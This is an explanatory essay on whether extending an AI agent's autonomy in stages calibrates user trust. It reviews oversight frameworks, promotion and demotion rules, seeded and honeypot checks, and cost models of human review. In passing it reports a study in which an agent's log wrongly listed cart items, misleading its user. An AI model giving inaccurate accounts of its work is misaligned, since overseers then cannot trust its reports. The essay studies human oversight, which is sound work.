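# Gradual and Immediate Autonomy: Does Extending an AI System's Freedom in Steps Calibrate User Trust?

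## Staged autonomy, immediate autonomy and calibrated trust

People who hand work to an AI system have to decide how much it may do without asking them. Under staged autonomy, the system starts with little freedom and gains more in steps, while under immediate autonomy it has full freedom from the first use. Advocates of staging argue that it aligns users' trust with what the system can do and makes the system easier to use.

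Ruth and Omar use the same agent, with the same tools, to handle their email and calendars. Ruth's agent gets its autonomy in steps. At first it only drafts replies and proposes meeting times, and she approves everything before it goes out. After a few weeks it sends routine replies alone and asks her about the rest, such as a message to a new client or one that mentions money. In the last step it answers, books and cancels without asking. Omar's agent can do all of this from the first morning. Two months later, the agent runs freely for both of them. Does Ruth now have a better idea than Omar of what it gets right and wrong? And did the two months take her more effort than they saved?

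Agents already do such work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists email triage among their milder uses. Ruth's three steps closely resemble the conditions tested in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), where an agent that wrote messages either needed approval for each one, deferred to the person when it detected a risk, or sent everything itself while the person could only watch.

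### Agents, trust and reliance

"Agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. Both definitions share the idea of an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code.

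An AI system's autonomy level is how much it may do without a person's approval or intervention. Raising the level is a promotion, and lowering it is a demotion. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat the level as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a less capable one can run unattended on simple, well-defined tasks.

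The usual starting point on trust is *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on pilots, plant operators and other users of machines. It defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the agent's work, delegating to it or leaving it unchecked. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. For example, Omar may distrust his agent and let it run anyway because he has no time to do otherwise.

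Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's measured reliability on the task. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) credits the idea to Bonnie Muir, who wrote in 1987 that a human supervisor must learn to match their trust to the machine's trustworthiness. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers still had no single definition of "appropriate trust" and often confused it with appropriate reliance.

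Usability is separate from calibration. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines it by effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, for specified users, goals and contexts. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. If Ruth needs a minute to check a draft, ten drafts take her at least ten minutes, and Omar is more efficient unless he spends longer than that correcting the agent's mistakes. Staging could therefore improve Ruth's calibration while making the system less usable for her.

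### Why more trust is not better trust

Lee and See begin with examples of too much trust and too little. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. A campaign to raise trust would have helped only the mills, so Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, still found researchers who aim for maximum trust regardless of the technology.

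Users need more than a correct overall level of trust. Lee and See also ask how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability (resolution) and whether it attaches to particular functions and situations (specificity). Ruth is better off knowing that the agent is reliable on meeting times and unreliable on prices than knowing only that it is right 70 percent of the time.

### Three measures, on ten emails

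Suppose the agent drafts ten replies and gets three wrong. It accepts a meeting Ruth cannot attend, quotes an old price, and promises a report that nobody has written. Its measured reliability on these emails is 70 percent.

The simplest measure of calibration is the user's trust rating minus the system's measured reliability, with both on the same scale. If Ruth expects the agent to get 90% of emails right and it gets 70% right, the gap is +20 points and she overtrusts it. If she expects 50%, the gap is −20 points and she trusts it too little. Most questionnaires do not allow this subtraction, because a rating of 6 out of 7 for "I can trust the system" is not a percentage of correct results. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, similarly criticizes much of the research for recording one overall trust rating, although calibration is a relation between trust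 and capability.

The reliability figure needs independent evidence too. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) asked 342 AI users in South Korea whether their trust matched their system's performance, and warns that this self-assessed calibration may differ from actual calibration. Ten emails are also too few for a precise estimate. Seven correct out of ten gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 35 to 93 percent for long-run reliability, so a gap of 20 points on this sample would not mean much.

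The other two measures concern behaviour. The over-reliance rate is the share of the agent's wrong outputs that the user accepts. The under-reliance rate is the share of its correct outputs that the user rejects or redoes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the same denominators, but only for cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed. The table also includes the correction rate, which is the share of all outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects.

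| What the user does with the ten drafts | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all ten | 3 of 3 (100%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | 0% |
| Rejects all ten | 0 of 3 (0%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 100% |
| Ruth: accepts six good drafts and two bad ones | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 20% |
| Rejects three good drafts and accepts the rest | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 30% |

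A user who only becomes more trusting moves towards the top row, rejecting fewer good drafts but accepting more bad ones. To lower both error rates, the user has to tell good drafts from bad. The overall level of trust can reveal little about this ability. The user in the bottom row rejects three drafts in ten, which is the right number for this agent, so the trust gap might well be zero, yet the user picks the wrong three. Cancro and colleagues similarly point out that knowing a system scored 99 percent in testing does not help a user work out whether the present case is the one in a hundred it gets wrong.

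These rates are hard to apply to Omar because they come from research on advice, in which a person sees a recommendation and then decides. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such studies, and in 20 of them participants made their own decision before they saw the AI's. Full autonomy gives the user no chance to decide before the agent acts. When Omar's agent sends all ten replies, he counts as having accepted the three wrong ones, so his over-reliance rate is 100 percent whatever he thinks of the agent, unless he goes through the sent folder and repairs them. A fairer comparison would have both users judge the same outputs after the two months, with the same power to reject them.

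Raees and Papangelis also point out that the simple rates do not show whether the user would have gone wrong anyway. If Ruth also had the old price in mind, the agent did not mislead her. Ten of the 22 studies therefore use a pair of measures that start from the person's own first answer. One measures how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and the other how often people who start out right keep their answer despite wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts over-reliance as a share of the cases in which the humans were right at first. Suppose Ruth would have handled eight of the ten emails correctly by herself, and one of the bad drafts she accepted was among those eight. Her over-reliance would then be one in eight, or 12.5 percent, compared with 67 percent under the simple rate. Because papers use different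 denominators, their over-reliance figures are often not comparable.

The term "calibrated trust" also needs careful reading, because researchers may report on trust without asking participants about it. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, typically by varying how trustworthy a tool is and recording how much people rely on it.

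### Permissions, exposure and reliability

Staged autonomy is only a schedule for when someone raises an agent's permissions. Over Ruth's two months, her exposure to the agent's work can also grow, and the agent may become more reliable if the developer ships a better model or the agent builds up notes on her preferences.

This matters because Omar's exposure grows too, and his agent gets the same updates. If Ruth's trust is better calibrated after two months than it was on the first day, the cause may be practice, which Omar has also had. Better software can even close the gap without any learning. If Ruth expected 90 percent from the start and an update lifts the agent from 70 to 90 percent, her gap falls from +20 to zero. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* excludes such lucky matches, because it counts trust as calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it.

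Exposure is also hard to measure. Walker and colleagues argue that drivers' experience with automation should be measured by the number of different situations they have met, not by hours or kilometres. A driver who has used lane-keeping on many wide motorway curves, but nowhere else, is still inexperienced. By the same reasoning, Ruth has learned nothing about how the agent answers a complaint from approving five hundred meeting confirmations. In a clean test of staging, both users would have the same agent and the same sequence of emails over the same period, and only their permissions would differ.

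### The argument and its premises

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) argue in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* that agents "should transition incrementally from assistive behavior toward governed autonomy" and should not go straight to end-to-end automation. Their three pillars are transparency, accountability and trustworthiness, which they illustrate with a customer service email agent. The paper does not test the claim, and they acknowledge that the framework "has not yet been validated through production deployment or comparative empirical evaluation". They cite earlier work for the idea that human oversight improves trust calibration.

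Most of their own reasoning is that, while an agent is unproven, people catch its errors and the organisation builds a record for deciding whether to give it more freedom. That could be a good reason to extend an agent's freedom in stages even if doing so never made any user's trust more accurate.

Some users want autonomy to be extended in stages. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a workplace study of an agent that joined team conversations uninvited, one participant objected that "it hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space", and some teams set their own limits on the agent so that trust could build incrementally. This is decent evidence about what people find acceptable, but not about whether their trust ended up accurate.

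For staging to calibrate trust better than immediate autonomy does, and at a tolerable price, roughly five things have to hold:

1. Users learn how reliable a system is from what they see it do.
2. They see more of its successes and mistakes at low autonomy levels.
3. Early mistakes cost less at those levels.
4. What users learn there still applies when the system has more freedom.
5. Users keep paying attention while they supervise.

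The least controversial claim is that users learn from watching. Lee and See hold that trust rests largely on observing how the automation behaves. But observation does not guarantee that trust will be accurate, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether users' trust converges on an accurate estimate as they gain experience.

Ruth seems to see more than Omar. She reads every draft, whereas he hears of a mistake only if somebody complains, and a client who is quoted the old price may be happy with it and say nothing. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) hypothesizes that people who check each step of an agent's work are more likely to find its mistakes, and so should end up with better-calibrated trust. But Lee and See, writing about older machines, point out that operators cannot observe automation that carries out actions, such as controlling a pump, unless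 they rely on it. Drafting avoids this problem for a single reply, since Ruth can read what the agent would have sent. It works less well for a long exchange, because she corrects each message before it goes out and so never sees how the agent handles its own earlier mistakes.

Even if errors do less harm under staged autonomy, that is no reason to think users learn more accurately from them. Omar might learn faster from losing a client than Ruth does from seeing a bad draft. Few people would choose to learn his way, which is a fair argument for staging but not evidence that it calibrates trust better. Staging also reduces the harm only if Ruth catches the error, and in the worked example she approved two of the three bad drafts before they went out.

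The weakest part of staged autonomy seems to be carrying over what users learn at low levels to higher ones. Ruth has learned how the agent drafts routine replies, but the last step lets it cancel meetings and make commitments to strangers. If her trust were as specific as Lee and See recommend, she would judge those functions separately, and the agent has yet to build a record on them. Walker and colleagues add that drivers tend to forget limits they have read about but never encountered on the road. An uneventful period at a low level could likewise lead Ruth to forget any warnings she received at the start.

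The remaining worry is that users will pay too little attention. Complacency means monitoring a system less than its failure rate and the stakes require, and approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after seeing many routine ones. Lee and See describe how complacency can reinforce itself, because people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even though faults still occur. If that happens to Ruth, she will correct fewer drafts each week, and the falling correction rate will look like a reason to promote the agent.

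## The steps and the rules for moving between them

A staged scheme needs a list of levels and a rule for moving between them. Ruth's agent has three levels, and so far it has moved up only because a few weeks had passed. Most published schemes have four or five levels and base promotion on the agent's record.

### What the person does at each level

Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role. They imagine one agent with a fixed model and tools, give it the same research request at each level, and vary only how much the user has to do. The table applies their roles to email.

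| Level | User's role | What the user does | With an email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and does the work, and calls on the agent for help | Ruth writes the reply and asks the agent to shorten it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent handles scheduling while Ruth answers clients |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, but does not edit the work directly | The agent asks how firm to be with a late payer, then writes |
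| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | The agent sends routine replies and asks before quoting a price |
| 5 | Observer | Reads a log and can only switch the agent off | The agent runs the inbox |

Ruth's middle step is level 4. Her last step falls just short of level 5 because she can still cancel a booking the agent made. Her first step is harder to place because she approves every message, while an approver at level 4 sees only the consequential ones.

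Feng and colleagues match levels to kinds of work. Level 1 suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 suits large numbers of low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except in closed test environments and for material so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse. The framework doesn't require an agent to move up through the levels, so a developer could release one at level 4 and leave it there.

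Climbing is the whole idea of the scheme that Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose, in which an agent learns a professional's way of working and earns autonomy one skill at a time. It has four tiers:

- **Observe only.** The agent watches how the professional works and produces nothing.
- **Sandbox.** It writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them.
- **Draft.** Its outputs are now meant for real use, but a person approves each one before it has any outside effect.
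- **Autonomous.** It acts alone under continuous monitoring, and the person steps in only for exceptions.

Because each skill has its own tier, Ruth's agent could be autonomous on meeting times while still in the sandbox on prices. This fits Lee and See's recommendation that trust attach to particular functions. The observation tier is less useful to her. The agent may learn a good deal about Ruth there, but it produces nothing she could judge it by. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends a more informative start called shadow mode, in which the system produces real outputs that have no effect on later work. Ruth could then compare the agent's replies with the ones she sent herself.

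### The promotion rule

Weber and Taneja divide an agent's outputs on one skill into consecutive windows of equal size and calculate the correction rate, ρ(W), for each window W.

After window t, the agent moves up one tier if it meets these conditions:

- **Improvement:** ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃), so the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- **Ceiling:** ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ, where τ is the highest correction rate the organization accepts.
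- **Quality score:** a set share of the outputs in the window reaches a set score. This condition applies only if the organization has a validated way of scoring outputs.
- **Authorization:** a person has explicitly approved the promotion, and the system has recorded the approval.

The move from observing to the sandbox needs only the authorization.

Suppose Ruth uses windows of 50 drafts and an illustrative ceiling of 5 percent. She corrects 6 drafts in the first window, then 5, 3 and 1, so the rates are 12, 10, 6 and 2 percent. The fourth window is the first under the ceiling, and its rate is also lower than the 12 percent of three windows earlier. The agent therefore qualifies after 200 drafts, provided Ruth agrees.

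The improvement condition would exclude an agent that needed exactly one correction in every window, because its correction rate would stay at 2 percent instead of falling. It would also exclude an agent that never needed correction. Anyone who adopts the rule would presumably want to waive this condition for an agent that starts well below the ceiling.

### When the reviewer misses errors

A bigger problem is that the correction rate counts the errors Ruth catches, and she may miss some. If she never "corrects" a good draft, the expected correction rate is the agent's true error rate multiplied by the share of errors she detects.

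Suppose the agent made three errors in each of the third and fourth windows, a true error rate of 6 percent. Ruth caught all three in the third window but only one in the fourth, so her record shows a fall from 6 percent to 2 percent, although the agent has not improved. The rule now promotes an agent whose true error rate is above the ceiling, and three in every 50 replies will go out wrong.

A window of 50 is a small sample, even if the reviewer catches every error. An agent with a true error rate of 6 percent has about a 42 percent chance of making two or fewer errors in the window and so staying within the ceiling by luck. If the reviewer catches only a third of the errors, the agent's chance of passing rises to about 92 percent.

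Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a reviewer may have stopped checking carefully, so they recommend that organizations also monitor the reviewer and run periodic seeded checks. If these checks use planted errors, Ruth can use the results to correct her figures. If she caught 10 of 30 planted errors, her detection rate would be about a third, and an observed correction rate of 2 percent would point to a true error rate of about 6 percent. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

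In *HAIF*, a framework for teams that work with AI, Bara (2026) also suggests planting errors and setting regular periods in which people do the work without AI, so that they stay able to judge the AI's work. Bara concedes that teams under pressure may drop these practices first. Nobody has yet tested the framework in the field.

People miss errors even when they are trying to find them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a large technology firm an agent that operates a web browser. Excluding runs that hit the time limit or had technical problems, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten at collecting recipes, and ten of twelve at working out the savings from annual aquarium passes. The person who got the pizza order wrong had believed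 an entry in the agent's log that listed three items in the cart, when there were only two. The researchers later built a clearer interface and tested it on another twelve people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. These studies are small and don't provide a detection rate that Ruth could use, but they suggest that perfect detection is a poor assumption.

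### Moving down, and staying put

The Digital Apprentice demotes an agent without anyone's approval when the correction rate on a skill, or the agent's uncertainty about unfamiliar requests, rises above a set limit. To return to the higher level, the agent must meet the full promotion rule again and receive a new authorization.

This may not help Ruth if the agent was promoted wrongly. At the autonomous tier she looks only at exceptions, so she will correct fewer outputs even if the agent makes just as many errors. The measure used to promote the agent could therefore easily fail to trigger a demotion.

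AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses a broader measure. Its *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a score from 0 to 100, calculated over an agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25 percent of the score; safety, consistency and compliance for 20 percent each; and efficiency for 15 percent. An agent that scores up to 40 can only read and list. From 41 it can also write, with human approval for high-risk actions. From 71 it can execute and modify, while the system flags anomalies for review. From 91 it has full access, and people audit its work afterwards.

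AWS requires a margin of five points for promotion so that an agent whose score hovers around 71 doesn't keep gaining and losing permissions. An agent needs 76 to enter the tier that begins at 71, and it has to stay above the promotion threshold for the whole window. It drops back only when it reaches the floor of 71, so an agent that wavers between 72 and 75 keeps its current tier. This probably matters to users too, since it is hard to form a stable idea of an agent that keeps switching between asking permission and acting alone.

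The weighted score can hide poor accuracy. If the accuracy score is the percentage of tasks done correctly, an agent with 84 for accuracy and 100 for everything else scores 96, enough for full access, while getting about one task in six wrong. Ruth's 5 percent ceiling would stop that agent at once. Lonkar proves that with any weighted average, one system can outscore another and still be worse on the dimension that matters most. AWS sets a separate floor for safety but describes none for accuracy. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), which describes agents that repair faults in Microsoft's Azure network, avoids the problem by requiring an agent to pass a threshold on every measure, including how often engineers override it.

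Tired reviewers can also distort the AWS score. The rate at which operators reject proposed actions caps the safety score, so a 30 percent rejection rate caps it at 70. If operators approve everything, the cap disappears. AWS partly addresses this with "honeypot" cases, made-up tasks with a known correct course of action that the framework mixes into the agent's ordinary work. These test whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, without relying on human reviewers.

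Nearly all these schemes make demotion quicker than promotion. Bara wants several clean work cycles before each promotion, but lets any team member demote an agent without asking. In Malik's system, an agent that fails too often on one type of incident loses authority for that type only, and if failures rise across incident types, the whole system can go back to giving advice. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, demotes an agent when repeated tests show that it has got worse, for example after a model upgrade. The asymmetry makes sense if unnecessary checking takes a few minutes and an unnoticed error can lose a client, but it is harder to defend where errors do little harm.

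### When a check pays for itself

A promotion rule asks whether the agent is good enough. It is also worth asking whether the checks are. A check pays for itself when

error probability × detection rate × cost of an error > cost of the check

Take an agent with 2 percent errors, a reviewer who catches all of them, and checks that take one minute. A hundred checks cost 100 minutes and stop two errors. They pay only if an error costs more than 50 minutes. The break-even point moves a good deal with the other figures:

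| Error rate | Share of errors caught | Cost of an error at which a one-minute check breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | all | 50 minutes |
| 2% | one third | 150 minutes |
| 6% | all | about 17 minutes |
| 6% | one third | 50 minutes |

Lonkar derives a slightly more general condition, under which review is worthwhile if the probability that an output is correct is below 1 − r − c/L. Here c is the cost of the check, L is the cost of an error, and r is the probability that an output is wrong after review. If reviewers miss some errors but never introduce any, r is the error rate times the share of errors they miss, and the condition reduces to the one above. If they also introduce errors, r is higher and review is less worthwhile.

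The loss counted for an error should also exclude what Ruth would spend fixing it if she caught it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) accounts for this repair and lets the reviewer choose how long to look. The chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and a missed error results in a loss of 600 minutes. Checking is then no longer worthwhile once the agent's error rate falls below 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent.

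Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, from about 4.3 minutes for an agent with 2 percent errors to 9.8 minutes for one with 6 percent. In both cases, 0.85 percent of the outputs still go out wrong. A better agent therefore saves time for a reviewer who follows this rule, but it doesn't reduce the errors that get through until its error rate is low enough that its outputs don't need checking.

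The model also estimates the time lost to miscalibrated trust. If the agent's error rate is above 8.5 percent and the reviewer underestimates it tenfold, the reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A reviewer who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer was told that the drafting model erred ten times less often than it did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none.

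### Why anyone would check only some of the work

If every output carries the same risk and costs the same to check, the inequality holds for all of them or for none, and a permanent halfway level makes no sense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows this with a formula for the expected cost per action:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β represents how unreviewed errors feed into later actions. When β is zero, the total cost changes in a straight line as a rises, so it is lowest when either everything or nothing is reviewed. When β is positive and h is less than c, the share that minimizes the total cost is a = (c − h) ÷ (2βh), as long as that is no more than 1. In the book's example, the agent should take 78 percent of its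 actions without review if the harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8 percent if the harm is 80 percent of the review cost.

Errors build up in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete ten steps without an error only about 35 percent of the time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) wrote an algorithm that places checks to minimize expected total time, and tested it with 48 people supervising simulated agents. Compared with a single check at the end, the intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. The checks saved about 29 percent of the time when the error came early, but made the task take 4.5 percent longer when it came late.

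The same algorithm would space its checks further apart as its estimate of the agent's accuracy rose, so it would extend autonomy in stages based on costs alone. One participant described wanting this, comparing the agent to a new employee who would have to show intermediate work until several tasks had gone well. But the agents' accuracy stayed fixed for each type of task, so no participant saw the checks become less frequent. The study measured time and preference, so it does not show whether anyone's trust became more accurate.

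Ruth's middle step has a different justification. Her emails differ in risk, so she can let meeting confirmations go out unchecked and still review anything that mentions money. Not every agent gives its user a way to sort like this. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services and calculated how much of the output a person would have to check to keep the remaining errors to 1 percent. When the tool stated no confidence, the person would have to check all of it. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49 percent, and the error limit held in 17 of 20 configurations. For summaries of real company filings, though, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong. Sorting by topic, as Ruth does, may be cruder, but it does not depend on the agent's stated confidence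 being accurate.

### Checks also yield information

The calculation so far depends on Ruth knowing the error rate. She does not know it at the start, and she learns it by checking.

Suppose she loses 30 minutes to each error she misses, and a check takes one minute and catches every error. Checking then saves time on average if the error rate is above 3.3 percent. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the agent errs 1 percent of the time and a 20 percent chance that it errs 10 percent of the time. Her expected error rate is 2.8 percent, so each check, taken alone, takes slightly more time than it saves on average.

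But she has a thousand emails ahead of her. Checking the first 50 takes 50 minutes and prevents about 42 minutes of damage, a net loss of 8 minutes. The bad agent would make about five errors in those 50 emails, and the good one would usually make none or one, so she will have a fair idea which one she has. If it is the bad one, she keeps checking and saves 1,900 minutes over the remaining 950 emails. Even if the chance of having the bad agent is only one in five, that later saving averages a little under 380 minutes, because she will sometimes misjudge the agent from 50 emails.

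The best economic case for staging is probably that checking is worthwhile at first, because the error rate is unknown, and can stop once the rate is known to be low.

 

The value of that information depends on how much work lies ahead. If only 60 emails remained, the same 50 checks would leave almost no work to save.

### When immediate autonomy is the better choice

On these figures, Omar is sometimes right to give his agent full freedom from the first morning. If the agent also files newsletters, and putting a misfiled one back takes a minute, then spending a minute checking each one takes more time than it saves, even if the agent gets half of them wrong. Immediate autonomy is also better when checking takes as long as doing the work, when the reviewer could not recognize an error, or when the job is too short to justify a trial period. It can also be better when somebody has already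 measured the same version of the agent on the same kind of work.

If Omar loses five hours to each wrong price quote, a one-minute check that catches every error saves time overall when more than about 0.33 percent of quotes are wrong. He would do better to let the agent file and confirm freely from the start and to review its quotes for a long time, perhaps permanently.

Some published schemes do not let a new agent start above the lowest tier. AWS starts every new agent there, however well it did in testing. Bara keeps an agent with no record on a type of task at the lowest tier even when errors would do little harm, and bars it from the task when they would do a lot of harm. A blanket rule is easy to enforce, but for work like filing newsletters its burden outweighs its benefit.

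None of this makes Omar's trust accurate, because he can be right to leave the agent alone and still have little idea how often it makes mistakes.

### Who decides each step

Feng and colleagues have the developer choose the level of autonomy first, by designing the agent for it. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run. A developer who changed the agent's tools or working environment would have to renew the certificate.

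*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases the permitted level on how much accountability an organization is willing to assume, and expects most real applications to stay at the lower three of its five levels. In AWS's design, the scoring system promotes and demotes the agent, although operators influence the score and can stop the agent. In the Digital Apprentice, a person must authorize every promotion, while the system handles demotion on its own.

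Users also set their own limits. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), an analysis of posts about the personal agent OpenClaw, describes a user who kept a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human". Users in these posts were comfortable setting limits before a run or reviewing the result after it, but disliked having to answer the agent's questions while it worked.

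Whether the person who authorizes a promotion also uses the agent affects calibration. Ruth reads the drafts and authorizes the promotion, so she can use what she has learned to decide. In a company, a manager might authorize it from a chart of correction rates, and the staff might find out only when the agent stops asking them. Recording the authorization shows who is accountable, but it does not improve that person's judgement of the agent. If Ruth has missed two errors in three, she will approve the promotion in good faith.

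Weber and Taneja's pilot compared ways of producing answers. It did not apply the promotion rule or measure any user's trust. They ran 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and had one AI model score another's answers on six qualities, such as grounding and actionability. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 once the system had turned the professional's material into explicit guidance. It fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, and a change of method brought it back to 0.957. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests.

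Malik reports that Azure's agents came to resolve more than 90 percent of well-understood network faults without human help after several months of progressive deployment. Malik does not compare them with agents that had full authority from the start, or report whether the engineers' trust in them was accurate.

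## How experience and errors change trust

Staged autonomy assumes that people learn how reliable an agent is by watching what it does. Advocates can also argue that first impressions last. If Omar's agent makes a serious mistake in an important email in its first week, he may never trust it properly again, whereas Ruth could have caught the mistake in a draft. The evidence on both points is indirect, since most of it comes from simple decision aids, simulated cars and a simulated house, and it does not compare staged with immediate autonomy.

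### An illustration of learning from outcomes

A common model of this kind of learning treats a user's belief as a running count of successes and failures. In an invented example, a new user expects 80 percent of the agent's actions to succeed, and holds that view about as firmly as someone who has watched eight actions succeed and two fail. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(8, 2). Each success adds one to the first number, each failure adds one to the second, and the expected success rate is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

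Ruth and Omar both start with a belief of Beta(8, 2), meaning they expect 80 percent of the agent's actions to succeed. The agent then arranges two meetings for each of them, taking ten actions per meeting. Ruth watches all twenty actions and sees ten fail, because the agent opens the wrong calendar or offers a time that is no longer free, and then tries again. Her belief becomes Beta(18, 12), so she now expects 60 percent of actions to succeed. Omar sees only the two meetings in his calendar, both correct, and his belief becomes Beta(10, 2), or 83 percent. Ruth now trusts the agent less than before and Omar trusts it more, although it behaved identically for both.

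The case for letting users watch single actions first is that Ruth gets ten times as many observations as Omar, including failures that the agent went on to repair. But she is estimating how often single actions succeed, while he is estimating how often whole tasks do. If they only want to know whether the agent will book the next meeting correctly, Omar's two results are direct evidence. Ruth's 60 percent is probably too pessimistic for that purpose, since an agent that retries can finish a job despite many failed steps. Her figure is more useful for actions the agent cannot take back, such as sending an email. She also knows which steps tend to go wrong.

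In the model, a surprising result changes the user's belief more than an expected one. For a user at Beta(8, 2), one failure lowers the expected success rate from 80 to 73 percent, while one success raises it only to 82 percent. The failure has about four times the effect, even though the user is reasoning correctly. The order of results doesn't affect the final belief. Ten failures followed by ten successes would bring this user to 60 percent, as would ten successes followed by ten failures. If early errors do lasting damage to trust, either people depart from the model or they stop using the agent before later successes can restore their trust.

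### How far people move after each result

People depart from it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults use one simulated AI for three tasks, with ten rounds of each. The AI was right 30 percent of the time when checking grammar, 60 percent when planning a day's travel and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures, and the order of the tasks varied. In each round, participants answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. Before each task, they also said how far a single success or failure would shift their estimate. From these predicted shifts, the researchers worked out each person's equivalent of Beta(8, 2).

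Participants' expectations moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the model implies (0.52 of the predicted step). Someone in Ruth's position who moved half as far would expect 70 percent after the twenty actions instead of 60. The exact fraction is uncertain, partly because many answers to the hypothetical questions failed the researchers' consistency checks, so the strictest analysis kept 3,430 updates from 7,200 rounds. Looser rules gave similar results (0.47 to 0.49), but any error in estimating people's starting beliefs would tend to make them look slower to learn than they are. Ten rounds per task are also too few to show whether slow learners eventually reach the expectations the model implies.

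Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured changes in trust in finer detail in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Each of 75 adults studied 150 pictures and then, in 40 rounds, had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. In each round, they chose alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again, and learned whether their final answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a line, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

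| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Person's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In comparable rounds, a failure moved trust roughly three times as far as a success. Some of this difference is unavoidable. An aid that is right 80 percent of the time succeeds four times for every failure, so for a user's trust rating to stay level, it has to drop four times as far after a failure as it rises after a success. At 70 percent reliability, the ratio is about 2.3 to 1. The observed ratio is therefore in the range expected from a user whose trust has settled. Yang and colleagues treat it as a negativity bias, in line with the common view that people lose trust faster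 than they build it, but it isn't good evidence that people overreact to errors.

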